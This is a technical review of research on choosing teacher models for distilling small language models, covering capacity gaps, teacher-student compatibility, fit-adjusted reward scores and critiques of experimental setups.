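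On word problems, every student did worst with the briefest solutions, and most did best with solutions of medium length. This limits the case for short outputs, because a solution can be too short for a small student as well as too long.

The commonsense results support the case better. The 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM student's score fell by 7.6 points from level 1 to level 6, while the 3-billion Llama student's fell by only 1.2. But the student's ability matters more here than its size. The 1-billion Llama lost 3.3 points, while the 3-billion BLOOM, an older model, lost 5.9. The Gemma student did best with no explanations, scoring 69.9 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the answers alone.

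They also checked whether detailed solutions helped only because they were longer. They repeated the text of level-1 solutions until they were about as long as level-5 ones, then trained the Gemma student on each set. On GSM8K, the student scored 47.6 with the original short solutions, 46.6 with the padded ones and 52.9 with the detailed ones. So extra text helped only when it added something new. However, the padding may have taught the student to repeat itself, so the test may understate the benefit of length.

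A higher-level solution also doesn't always show more of the working. One sample problem requires computing 11⁴. GPT-4o's level-2 solution multiplies step by step, getting 121, then 1,331, then 14,641. Its level-6 solution has more commentary but gives 14,641 without the intermediate steps. A student might find the "simpler" version easier because it contains more of the arithmetic.

The group then compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and the datasets' own human-written solutions as teachers. The most accurate teacher didn't always produce the best student, though stronger students gained more from stronger teachers. In mathematics, students learned more from the models' solutions than from the human ones, even though the human ones were almost always correct. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the human explanations were much better.

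This is weaker evidence against strong teachers than it may seem, because the group gave the models the correct answer to each question before asking for an explanation. A strong teacher's main advantage is usually that it gets more answers right, but here no teacher had to find the answer, so the experiment mostly compares how well teachers explain an answer they were given. The result is a good reason to look at the explanations before choosing a teacher, but it doesn't reliably show how much a developer would lose by using a weaker one on unsolved problems.

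### Capacity or style?

Li, Yue and colleagues give three findings to explain why small students struggle, two of which compare models of equal size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than its general counterpart, so they suggest that small models lack the background to follow difficult solutions. The gap was also wider in base models than in versions already tuned as assistants. Parameter count can't explain either difference, which suggests that a student's preparation matters, and a developer can improve preparation without making the model larger.

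The third finding is that training on long traces caused the largest shifts in words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which mark a manner of speaking and have no mathematical content. To measure these shifts, one can look up how highly the student would have ranked each token it writes before it was fine-tuned. The lower the rank, the more training changed the student at that position. If "wait" was the original model's 500th choice, for example, training changed a lot there.

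The finding shows where training changed the student, but not whether the change in style made its answers worse. Style is a plausible cause because supervised fine-tuning pushes a student hard towards "wait" if it would never have written the word itself. But the 32-billion-parameter student probably also had to learn to write "wait", and it gained 13.7 points. If the same shifts were found in that student, they couldn't explain the small students' losses on their own.

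When a capable model writes "Wait", it usually goes on to check its work. A small student may learn the word without learning to check. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of failure. Students tend to copy the form of the reasoning while missing the steps that affect its conclusion, which make up only about 4.7% of a trace's steps. The training loss counts every token equally, so thousands of tokens of routine text could easily outweigh these few steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, raise a similar doubt about small models that improve in mathematics after fine-tuning. Small changes to the wording of a problem can make these models fail, which suggests that part of what they learned is how an answer should look.

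Experiments by Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence that form matters. They also had GPT-4o rewrite its solutions in symbolic logic while keeping the same steps. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, this lowered the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM student's score from 54.9 to 41.1, Gemma's from 69.9 to 61.8 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's from 78.8 to 72.1. The group concludes that format has little effect on small models, but these are among the largest drops in the paper. The strongest student lost the least, so an unfamiliar style seems to hurt weak students more, and it may be wrong to treat style and ability as rival explanations.

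Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found a more mundane explanation for part of the gap. They made teachers of intermediate style by averaging the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary assistant:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{assistant}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher is the pure reasoning model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the pure assistant. As $\lambda$ increases, the solutions get shorter, and past a certain point the teacher stops writing the long monologue. The group built teachers from three pairs of models at six values of $\lambda$, and trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on the teachers' solutions. They used only problems that every version of a teacher had solved, so all the students of a given pair were trained on the same problems.

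Students' accuracy rose as their teachers' solutions got shorter, as Li, Yue and colleagues would predict. But most of the gain came from fewer answers running past the length limit. Students of teachers that wrote long solutions were often cut off before they finished, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Among finished answers, accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of student and teacher pair as the teacher's solutions got shorter. This comparison favors long traces, because the problems their students finished were probably easier. Still, a developer who sees a small student fail on long traces should first count how many of its answers were cut off.

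Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the style after training by deleting a part of the weight change that students of the more long-winded teachers had in common. The rate of words such as "wait" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of what it had been, and the students went back to writing short, complete solutions. But no edit brought average accuracy above that of the untrained student, as should have happened if the long traces had taught useful mathematics that the style kept the students from using.

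This is evidence that style isn't the only obstacle, but it doesn't prove a capacity limit. The short-answer teacher could solve every training problem, so the students may have had little to learn from the long traces. The training itself may also have been poor, since the student scored lower than before training in 41 of the 54 combinations of student, teacher pair and $\lambda$, and often did so even with the shortest solutions. The shifts in stylistic words are better evidence of a mismatch than of a capacity limit. But the small students' trouble with long traces probably has several causes, and the length limit is the easiest to rule out.

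### Simplified data for small chat models

An assistant has to do much more than solve problems with a single right answer, and developers of small chat models have also simplified what they teach. The clearest example is a family of three open models from Hugging Face, which *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The models have 1.7 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters.

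The team fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on SmolTalk, a collection of 1.1 million instructions with answers. Its largest part, MagPie-Ultra, has 431,000 conversations written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The rest includes summaries, rewritten emails, mathematics, code and about 87,500 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a precisely formatted request to another program.

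For its two smaller models, the SmolLM2 team removed complex instruction-following tasks, such as function calling, and the hard examples from MagPie-Ultra, citing the models' limited capacity. The remaining MagPie-Ultra conversations still came from the 405-billion-parameter model, which is 3,000 times the size of the smallest student. SmolLM2 is therefore an example of giving small students easier tasks without choosing a weaker teacher.

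The report includes no test of this choice. The team ran new experiments to choose the smaller models' pre-training text, but all its published comparisons of chat data use the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A direct test would train the 360-million-parameter model once on all of SmolTalk and once on the simplified version, then compare how well the two resulting models follow instructions and hold a conversation. A third run, on a random subset of SmolTalk as large as the simplified version, would help separate the effect of easier data from the effect of less data.

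The assumption is sensible. A 135-million-parameter model that can't call functions reliably may be better off not trying, and dropping a skill nobody will use does no harm. But the same reasoning could justify removing too much. Requests with several requirements are common in chat, and a student that never trains on them may get worse at following instructions, whatever its capacity.

In one comparison that does bear on the choice of teacher, the team fine-tuned the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model on MagPie-Ultra and on MagPie-Pro, an earlier collection of multi-turn conversations that came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

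| Test | 70-billion teacher | 405-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| Conversation, scored out of 10 by an LLM judge (MT-Bench) | 5.40 | 5.22 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Training on the larger teacher's data gave better results in mathematics and instruction following, slightly worse results in conversation and no difference in knowledge. We can't attribute the gains to the teacher's size, because the 405-billion model also belongs to a newer generation, its conversations have three turns instead of two, and Ben Allal and colleagues filtered them for quality. But the student has 1.7 billion parameters, well within the range where Li, Yue and colleagues would expect trouble, and it learned from a teacher more than 200 times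 its size with no obvious harm beyond the slight drop in conversation. The learnability gap may be smaller for ordinary chat data, where even a very large teacher's answers are fairly short, than for long mathematical traces.

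## The compatibility view: the fit of a teacher's answers matters more than its size

On the compatibility view, a teacher's value depends on how close its answers are to those the student would already write. If that is right, the best teacher should differ from student to student, even among students of the same size. A teacher that is best for every student probably just gives better answers, and fit isn't needed to explain its success.

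### Twenty teachers for small chat assistants

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on chat assistants in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They collected 100,000 instructions, had 19 open models from six families answer all of them, and fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each model's answers. They used a twentieth teacher, GPT-4, only in a separate comparison. Each student's score is the average, in percent, of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. The table gives the scores for ten of the teachers. The scores are low because both benchmarks compare the student with a version of GPT-4.

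| Teacher | Qwen2, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Minitron, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
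| Qwen2.5, 7B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4.4 | 8.0 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Within a family, the larger model is not always the better teacher, a finding Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was a better teacher than the 27-billion one for four of the five students, and by at least 1.4 points for three of them. The 70-billion Llama also beat the 405-billion one for four students, though never by more than 0.7 points. In two families missing from the table, the 7-billion Qwen2 beat the 72-billion one and Phi-3 Small beat Phi-3 Medium for all five students.

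This does not mean that weaker teachers are better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model came first or second among the 19 teachers for every student. The smallest teacher, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, came last for four students and next to last for the fifth. Within the Qwen2.5 family, students mostly improved as the teacher grew from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse up to 32 billion, then improved sharply at 72 billion.

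### Which differences are real?

The group repeated part of the experiment with a larger student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These are its results with the Qwen2.5 teachers:

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Published average | Average of the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 11.48 | 15.90 | 13.74 | 13.69 |
| 7B | 18.70 | 25.90 | 21.61 | 22.30 |
| 14B | 17.50 | 28.60 | 21.10 | 23.05 |
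| 32B | 16.20 | 27.80 | 20.14 | 22.00 |
| 72B | 29.73 | 30.90 | 30.99 | 30.32 |

In the published averages, students get slightly worse as the teacher grows from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But those averages include AlpacaEval's raw win rate, which the group's definition of average performance leaves out. Under that definition, students of the 14-billion teacher score higher than students of the 7-billion one, and the averages for the 7- and 32-billion teachers' students differ by only 0.3 points.

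To measure how much such scores vary by chance, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Minitron student on four random subsets of 80,000 instructions, all answered by one teacher. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.375, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.53 for the difference between two students. The published gap of 0.51 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter teachers is no larger than this. The gap of 1.47 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter teachers is nearly three times this standard deviation, but it mostly disappears under the two-column average.

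The true uncertainty is probably greater. The four subsets came from the same 100,000 instructions, so they overlapped heavily, and all four students were tested on the same prompts. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts. If each verdict were a plain win or loss, the choice of test prompts alone would give the 8-billion-parameter student's average a standard error of about 1.2 points.

So the middle three Qwen2.5 teachers are best treated as tied, and so are the two large Llamas. The Llama tie matters to a developer because the 405-billion-parameter model needs far more computing power to generate answers than the 70-billion one, and here its answers didn't produce better students. The 9-billion Gemma's advantage is more believable for the small students, but the 8-billion student did slightly better with the 27-billion Gemma. The jump of more than eight points from the 32- to the 72-billion Qwen2.5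 is far too large to plausibly be noise.

### A reward adjusted for fit

Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. The analogy suits the capacity view better than their own, since a college textbook is too hard for a child no matter who wrote it. They measure fit by the student's average SFT loss on a teacher's answers before any training. This loss is low when the student already assigns those answers high probability, so it is closer to a measure of familiarity than difficulty.

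Low loss can't be the whole criterion, because a teacher that gave every question the same dull reply would be easy to imitate and useless. The group therefore starts from the quality of the answers and discounts it for poor fit. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, supplies the average reward $r$. With $L$ for the student's average loss, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward is

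$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the discount. At $\beta = 0$, the score depends only on quality, and when $\beta$ is very large, it ranks teachers by $r/L$. Xu and colleagues use $\beta = 3$.

As an invented example, suppose a large teacher's answers have an average reward of 12 and give the student a loss of 1.0 per token, while a smaller teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6. With $\beta = 3$, the large teacher's CAR is $12/(1 + 3 \times 1.0) = 3.00$, and the smaller teacher's is $10/(1 + 3 \times 0.6) = 3.57$. The smaller teacher has the higher CAR despite its lower reward, and this holds for any $\beta$ above about 0.71.

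One weakness of the formula is that its ranking can depend on the reward model's zero point. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, so usually only the differences between its scores are meaningful and its zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 6 from both rewards in this example leaves the difference in quality unchanged, but the scores become $6/4 = 1.50$ and $4/2.8 = 1.43$, so the large teacher ranks first. If the rewards were negative, poor fit would improve a teacher's score. A developer who uses CAR with a different reward model can't assume that $\beta = 3$ will still work.

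### How much does fit explain?

To test CAR, the group used it to rank the 19 teachers for each student and compared that ranking with the one from actual fine-tuning. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares CAR with its two ingredients, the reward from the best of three reward models and the student's perplexity (the exponential of its loss).

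| Student | Reward alone | Perplexity alone | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 0.875 | 0.560 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.884 | 0.435 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.746 | −0.061 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.909 | 0.602 | 0.905 |
| Minitron, 4B | 0.939 | 0.626 | 0.944 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.432 | 0.889 |

The reward model uses no information about the student, yet its ranking is almost as good as CAR's. CAR's average gain of 0.018 is about what would result from ranking one teacher two positions from its correct place instead of five. Most of the gain comes from one student, Qwen2.5, and for Llama 3.2 the adjustment makes the ranking slightly worse. With a weaker reward model, reward alone averages 0.804 and CAR 0.798, although Xu and colleagues describe CAR as better in that case too. If they chose $\beta$ by looking at these same students, 0.018 overstates the gain.

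The perplexity column is ambiguous because Xu and colleagues don't state whether they ranked low or high perplexity as better. If they ranked low perplexity as better, the figures mean that familiar answers were moderately better for the student, as the compatibility view predicts. But they may have ranked high perplexity as better, since they introduce it as a measure of difficulty and note that other work treats harder examples as more valuable. In that case, the same figures mean that students generally did better with less familiar answers. The small improvement from dividing by loss is only indirect evidence that familiarity helps among teachers of similar quality.

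Based on these numbers, a developer who can make only one measurement should measure the quality of the answers with a good reward model. Fit is also worth checking when two teachers score similarly.

### Teachers from the student's own family

The best evidence for compatibility is in the individual results, which the average correlations hide. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant ranked eighth out of 19 as a teacher for four of the students, but first for the fifth, the base model from which Alibaba made that assistant. Similarly, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant ranked first for the Gemma student and between fourth and tenth for the others. Better answers can't explain these differences, because every student received the same answers from each teacher.

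Xu and colleagues conclude that students learn more from teachers in their own model family, but some students in their data did badly when taught by the assistant version of themselves. That teacher ranked second-worst of 19 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 student and second-worst of 11 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 student. These results suggest that familiar answers help a student only if they are also good.

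Training each of two students on answers from each of two teachers separates fit from quality more cleanly. Feuer and Hegde (2025) did this in *WILDCHAT-50M*, which introduces a large collection of answers from more than 50 models to real users' prompts. They trained two base models on 250,000 conversations from the assistant version of each. The table gives the results in percent.

| Student | Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Average of nine benchmarks |
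|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.1 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2, 7B | 17.3 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.9 | 35 | 39 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Qwen2, 7B | 27.1 | 40 | 43 |

Each student did better with answers from its own family's teacher. If one teacher's answers were better overall, both students should have done better with that teacher. The experiment is small, as Feuer and Hegde acknowledge, and the Llama student's average barely changed. Quality can also matter much more than fit. The same Llama student reached 41.0% on AlpacaEval with answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, almost twice its score with answers from its own family's 8-billion-parameter assistant.

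Two experiments support the effect in other settings. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that text from another family's model transferred poorly to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. It also reversed the roles to check that the other family's text wasn't just worse. A 1-billion Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, and did worse on two tests of commonsense and science. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) shows that belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee a fit. On a programming benchmark, an 8-billion Qwen3 student scored 1.94% lower with data from a stronger 30-billion Qwen3 than with its own data. The 30-billion model lost 2.8% when trained on the smaller model's data, though part of that loss may come from the smaller model's weaker solutions.

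A shared family may matter because the two models have the same tokenizer and much of the same pre-training text, so they are likely to predict similar next words. The token-overlap measure also captures this similarity. But a same-family teacher may pass on traits that nobody can see in its answers, so a developer shouldn't choose one on fit alone.

### Judges and style

All of Xu and colleagues' main results rest on LLM judges, which can reward length and presentation. This could have had a large effect on their comparison with GPT-4. They fine-tuned the Minitron student on answers from GPT-4 and six open models to a different set of 100,000 instructions. The student trained on GPT-4's answers came last, with an average score of 5.72. The next lowest scored 8.62, and the one trained on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 16.15. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers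 were shorter and that the judges rated them lower as a result.

If answer length is the reason, the result is weak evidence of how much GPT-4 can teach. But length is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the GPT-4 student also had the lowest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 6.63% against 9.52% for the next lowest. Either the length correction is incomplete, or the judges marked the answers down for something else, such as plainer formatting or less detail. The judges were GPT models, so any bias toward related models should have helped this student.

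Feuer and Hegde studied what students inherit from their teachers by training the same Llama base model on answers from either the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, then counting formatting marks in answers to 80 prompts.

| Model | Bold passages | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B (teacher) | 741 | 135 |
| Its student | 808 | 149 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (teacher) | 406 | 22 |
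| Its student | 331 | 32 |

The students copied their teachers' formatting closely. The two teachers are practically tied on AlpacaEval, but Qwen's student scored 41.0% and Llama's student scored 24.9%. Length is unlikely to explain the gap, because the win rate was length-controlled and the answers from Qwen's student were only about 6% longer in the formatting sample. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with fixed answers, the two students scored 30% and 31%.

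The same contrast appears across all six teachers that Feuer and Hegde compared. AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4% to 41.0%, while MMLU-Pro scores stayed between 29% and 33%. The spread on IFEval was in between, from 26% to 38%, so the choice of teacher affected more than how the answers looked.

On five of the 80 prompts, the Qwen student beat the Llama student but lost to the Llama teacher. In four of the five, the judge cited factual errors as a main reason for the Llama student's low score, which suggests that the student had learned its teacher's style but not its knowledge. Five prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who picks a teacher by win rate, because the winner may be the teacher whose style a small model can copy most easily.

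Style may explain much of the odd Qwen2.5 curve. The 72-billion-parameter model probably writes in a style that LLM judges score highly and that even a 1.5-billion-parameter student can imitate. Style may also explain why reward models predict student scores so well. Reward models and LLM judges are both supposed to track human preferences, so they may favor the same style. The 0.871 for reward alone would then partly measure agreement between two judges, and Xu and colleagues' comparison would understate the importance of fit.

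### The same teachers without preference judges

*Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the largest teacher is still at a disadvantage when no judge compares answers. It used the same 19 teachers' answers to 50,000 of the same prompts. It scored students on IFEval, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. For each of five small students, the paper compared the 405-billion-parameter Llama with the teacher that CAR picked. For four students, that was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, less than a hundredth of the Llama's size.

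CAR's pick won all 15 comparisons. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama student, it raised IFEval from 27.9% to 30.5% and TruthfulQA from 42.3% to 44.3%. Most of the gains are small enough that each could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to make all of them positive. So judges' taste isn't the only reason the largest teacher did poorly.

These comparisons change the teacher's family along with its size. Within a family, teacher size made little difference. The 3- and 72-billion Qwen2.5 teachers were within 0.6 points of each other on every test for the three Qwen students, and the 70- and 405-billion Llamas were within 0.4 points for the Llama student. The 405-billion Llama therefore lost mainly to teachers from another family. A 14-billion Qwen2.5 student scored 55.8% on IFEval with the strongest teacher and 60.3% with CAR's pick, a wider gap than for any of the small students.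 Under the capacity view, the gap should shrink as the student grows.

The group's own method, PerSyn, chooses a teacher for each prompt instead of one for the whole dataset. It scores every candidate answer by

$$(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{quality}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fit}}$$

where $r_{\text{fit}}$ is the student's average log-probability for the tokens of the answer. Both parts are put on a common scale first, which avoids CAR's problem with the zero point. To save the cost of collecting 19 answers to every prompt, the group trains a small model on 2,500 prompts to predict which teacher will score best.

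PerSyn did better than CAR in almost every comparison, and it sent over 95% of prompts to the smaller teachers. The best results came at $\alpha = 0.4$, which puts somewhat more weight on quality than on fit. Removing either quality or fit from the score did some harm, but removing quality hurt every student more. These results agree with the correlations in Xu and colleagues' data, and they come from tests that don't depend on a judge's preferences. A few prompts needed a strong teacher. In mathematics, a good 7-billion-parameter specialist solved only 7.4% of the problems that PerSyn had sent to long-reasoning models.

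### A weaker teacher for reasoning

The best-known reversal outside chat comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 1,000 experiments on building a dataset of reasoning traces. It compared three teachers. Each wrote 31,600 solutions, and the student was always the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. The scores are average percentages across eight tests in mathematics, programming and science.

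| Teacher | Student trained on programming data | Student trained on mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model of the top two teachers, beating QwQ by 9 points on a programming benchmark and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. But QwQ produced the better student by 1.9 and 2.6 points, with standard errors of about half a point. Phi-4, the smallest of the three, was by far the worst teacher. After training on programming data, its student scored 0.5% on the programming tests, so low that a formatting failure seems a more likely cause than difficulty.

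The result doesn't show that fit was the reason. QwQ belongs to the same family as the student, which is consistent with the compatibility view, but its traces may be better teaching material for any student. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it used only one student. Repeating it with a Llama student would help. The ranking also depends on the goal, since the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics data did better on the programming tests, at 14.9% against 10.9%.

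Later work has looked for better ways to predict which models will teach reasoning well. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, which combines each token's rank and improbability under the student model. When used to choose among six teachers, with only 200 traces from each, it selected ones whose students performed nearly as well as the best teacher's. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes another score, GRACE, which had a correlation of 0.88 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's results on competition mathematics. A simpler measure, G-Norm, reached 0.90 in the same test. Neither experiment tested these scores on open-ended chat.

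### A multilingual test from 2026

The largest recent comparison that includes chat is *Polyglot Teachers*. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) used ten teachers to produce training data in six languages, including Arabic and Japanese, and trained 240 students from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model. They scored each teacher by combining properties of its data, such as variety and fluency, with the student's improvement in cultural knowledge, conversation and mathematics. An average teacher scores zero.

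Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came first with 0.73, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion came ninth with 0.14. In a regression, neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark scores significantly predicted its value. This is only limited evidence that size doesn't matter, because just nine teachers had a known size and the estimate is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a useful benefit. Within families, larger teachers did better on average. The Gemma teachers with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.47, 0.60 and 0.73, and the 70-billion Llama beat the 8-billion one by about half a point. So the Larger Models' Paradox didn't recur in the main experiment, and differences between families mattered at least as much as differences in size.

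The group then tried other students in three of the languages and found some reversals. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the best teacher in the Gemma family was the 4-billion-parameter model. The teacher rankings for any two students had correlations between 0.57 and 0.87, so a teacher that worked well for one student usually worked well for the others, though not equally well.

Miranda and colleagues recommend a teacher from the student's own family when nothing better is known. Such a teacher came first or second for three of the four students. The exception was Llama, a family that is weak in these languages. The scoring method partly explains this result, because teachers score higher when the student's base model assigns their answers high probability, which it usually does for teachers in its own family. A separate test on Tagalog avoids that problem by using an outside benchmark.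 In that test, a 4-billion Gemma student improved when GPT-4o mini was replaced with a higher-scoring teacher, Aya Expanse, and improved substantially again with a Gemma teacher.

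## The stronger-teacher view: the gap matters less under realistic conditions

Those who favor stronger teachers object that researchers have mostly found the capacity gap under conditions no developer would use. Kajitsuka and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They criticized three features of the mathematics experiment in which Li, Yue and colleagues found that small students did worse with large teachers and long traces, then ran a new test without those features. Their criticisms are good, but the new test favors strong teachers less clearly than their conclusions suggest.

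### Students that got worse

Li, Yue and colleagues compared their students only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reused the published code and data with six Qwen2.5 assistants of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also measured each student's score before training. In most cases, training lowered the score. For a small student, the "better" teacher was usually the one that lowered it less, and a developer would have gotten the best result by not training the student at all.

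A teacher may do little damage because its answers are almost what the student would have written anyway, so training on them barely changes the student. That is an advantage only when change is harmful, so teachers ranked by how much they harm the student may rank differently on a task where training helps.

The group leaves the cause of the harm open. These students were already good at mathematics for their size. The new solutions may have been worse than those in their original training, or may have made them forget some of what they had learned.

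In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) independently found the same kind of harm. They fine-tuned nine assistants on 8,000 to 220,000 long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and compared each assistant's scores on three mathematics tests before and after. After 8,000 traces, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student dropped from 50% to 45%, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student lost about three-quarters of its accuracy. The Qwen2.5 student recovered with more data, reaching 66% with 32,000 traces. Li, Yue and colleagues used 5,383 long traces, so their students probably stopped in the range where long traces do the most harm.

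These results also support the capacity view. The Gemma student started at 24% and had recovered only to 15% after 220,000 traces, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 14% to 11%. Luo and colleagues used only one teacher, so their results don't show whether an easier one would have worked better for these two students. But following the usual advice to collect more data would still have left both students worse than they started.

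The missing baseline matters much less in the chat experiments. Xu and colleagues started from base models, which almost any teacher would improve, so even the low-ranked teachers are unlikely to have made their students worse.

### One-tenth of the updates

Li, Yue and colleagues' remedy for the gap was Mix Distillation, a blend of difficult and easy data. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixture's students had also trained with different settings. An update is one adjustment of the student's parameters. If the developer has $N$ examples, goes through them $E$ times, processes $b$ at once and pools $a$ such batches before each adjustment, then

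$$\text{updates} = \frac{N \times E}{b \times a}$$

Every student went through its data twice. For the ordinary students, $b = 2$ and $a = 1$, which gives $2N/2 = N$ updates. For the students trained on the mixture, $b = 5$ and $a = 4$, which gives $2N/20 = N/10$. The comparison of teacher sizes used 4,539 problems, so the ordinary students got 4,539 updates and the mixture's students got about 454. The larger batches were probably meant to ensure that each update included both kinds of data.

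When training lowers accuracy, a method that trains a tenth as much has an advantage. When the group gave every method the larger batches, a 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the large teacher's data did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. Students with fewer updates also lost less accuracy, regardless of the data they were trained on.

This removes much of the reported evidence for Mix Distillation, but it doesn't show that mixing fails. Li, Yue and colleagues designed the method for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and they report that a 7-billion student tends to do well with a large teacher. Somebody still needs to repeat the comparison with a 1- or 3-billion student. The error doesn't affect their main results, because the students of the small and large teachers had the same batch size and number of examples.

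### Problems that only one teacher can solve

The two students had the same number of examples because of cross-teacher filtering, which keeps only the training problems that both teachers answer correctly. Suppose a weak teacher solves 60 of 100 problems and a strong one solves 90, with 58 solved by both. Both students then train on those 58. Filtering removes 2 of the weak teacher's correct solutions and 32 of the strong teacher's, including most of its solutions to hard problems.

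This is a sensible way to find out which teacher explains a given problem better. But a developer who has paid for 90 correct solutions will use all 90, so the filter removes one of the main reasons for using a strong teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* makes a related simplification by leaving out teachers that did well with every student, so that choosing among the remaining six would be difficult. In practice, a developer would use one of the omitted teachers.

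The third criticism is that some students were larger than their teachers. The small teacher in the original experiment had 3 billion parameters, while the students had up to 70 billion. Predictably, a 14-billion model learned more from a 72-billion teacher than from one much weaker than itself, and this accounts for part of the apparent trend with student size. The criticism matters less for the comparison of short and long traces, where both teachers had 32 billion parameters.

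### A test on tasks where training helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues ran their own experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. Earlier research had found that many worked examples in the prompt help strong models on these tasks but not in mathematics, and the group expected training to follow the same pattern.

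They gave four teachers and four students a few worked examples of each task, without training them, and kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 points higher than the students'. Most tasks have 250 problems, 150 for training and 100 for testing. One pair of teachers differed in size (Qwen2.5 assistants with 14 and 72 billion parameters) and the other in trace length (the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and the reasoning model QwQ). The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and learned from every training problem their teacher answered correctly.

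Training helped consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison of teacher size and on 10 in the comparison of trace length. The capacity view predicts that the weaker teacher does better with the smallest students and loses its lead as the students grow. The group found this pattern on eight of those 11 tasks for teacher size, but on only two of those 10 for trace length. With Gemma 2 teachers of 9 and 27 billion parameters, they found it on one task out of five.

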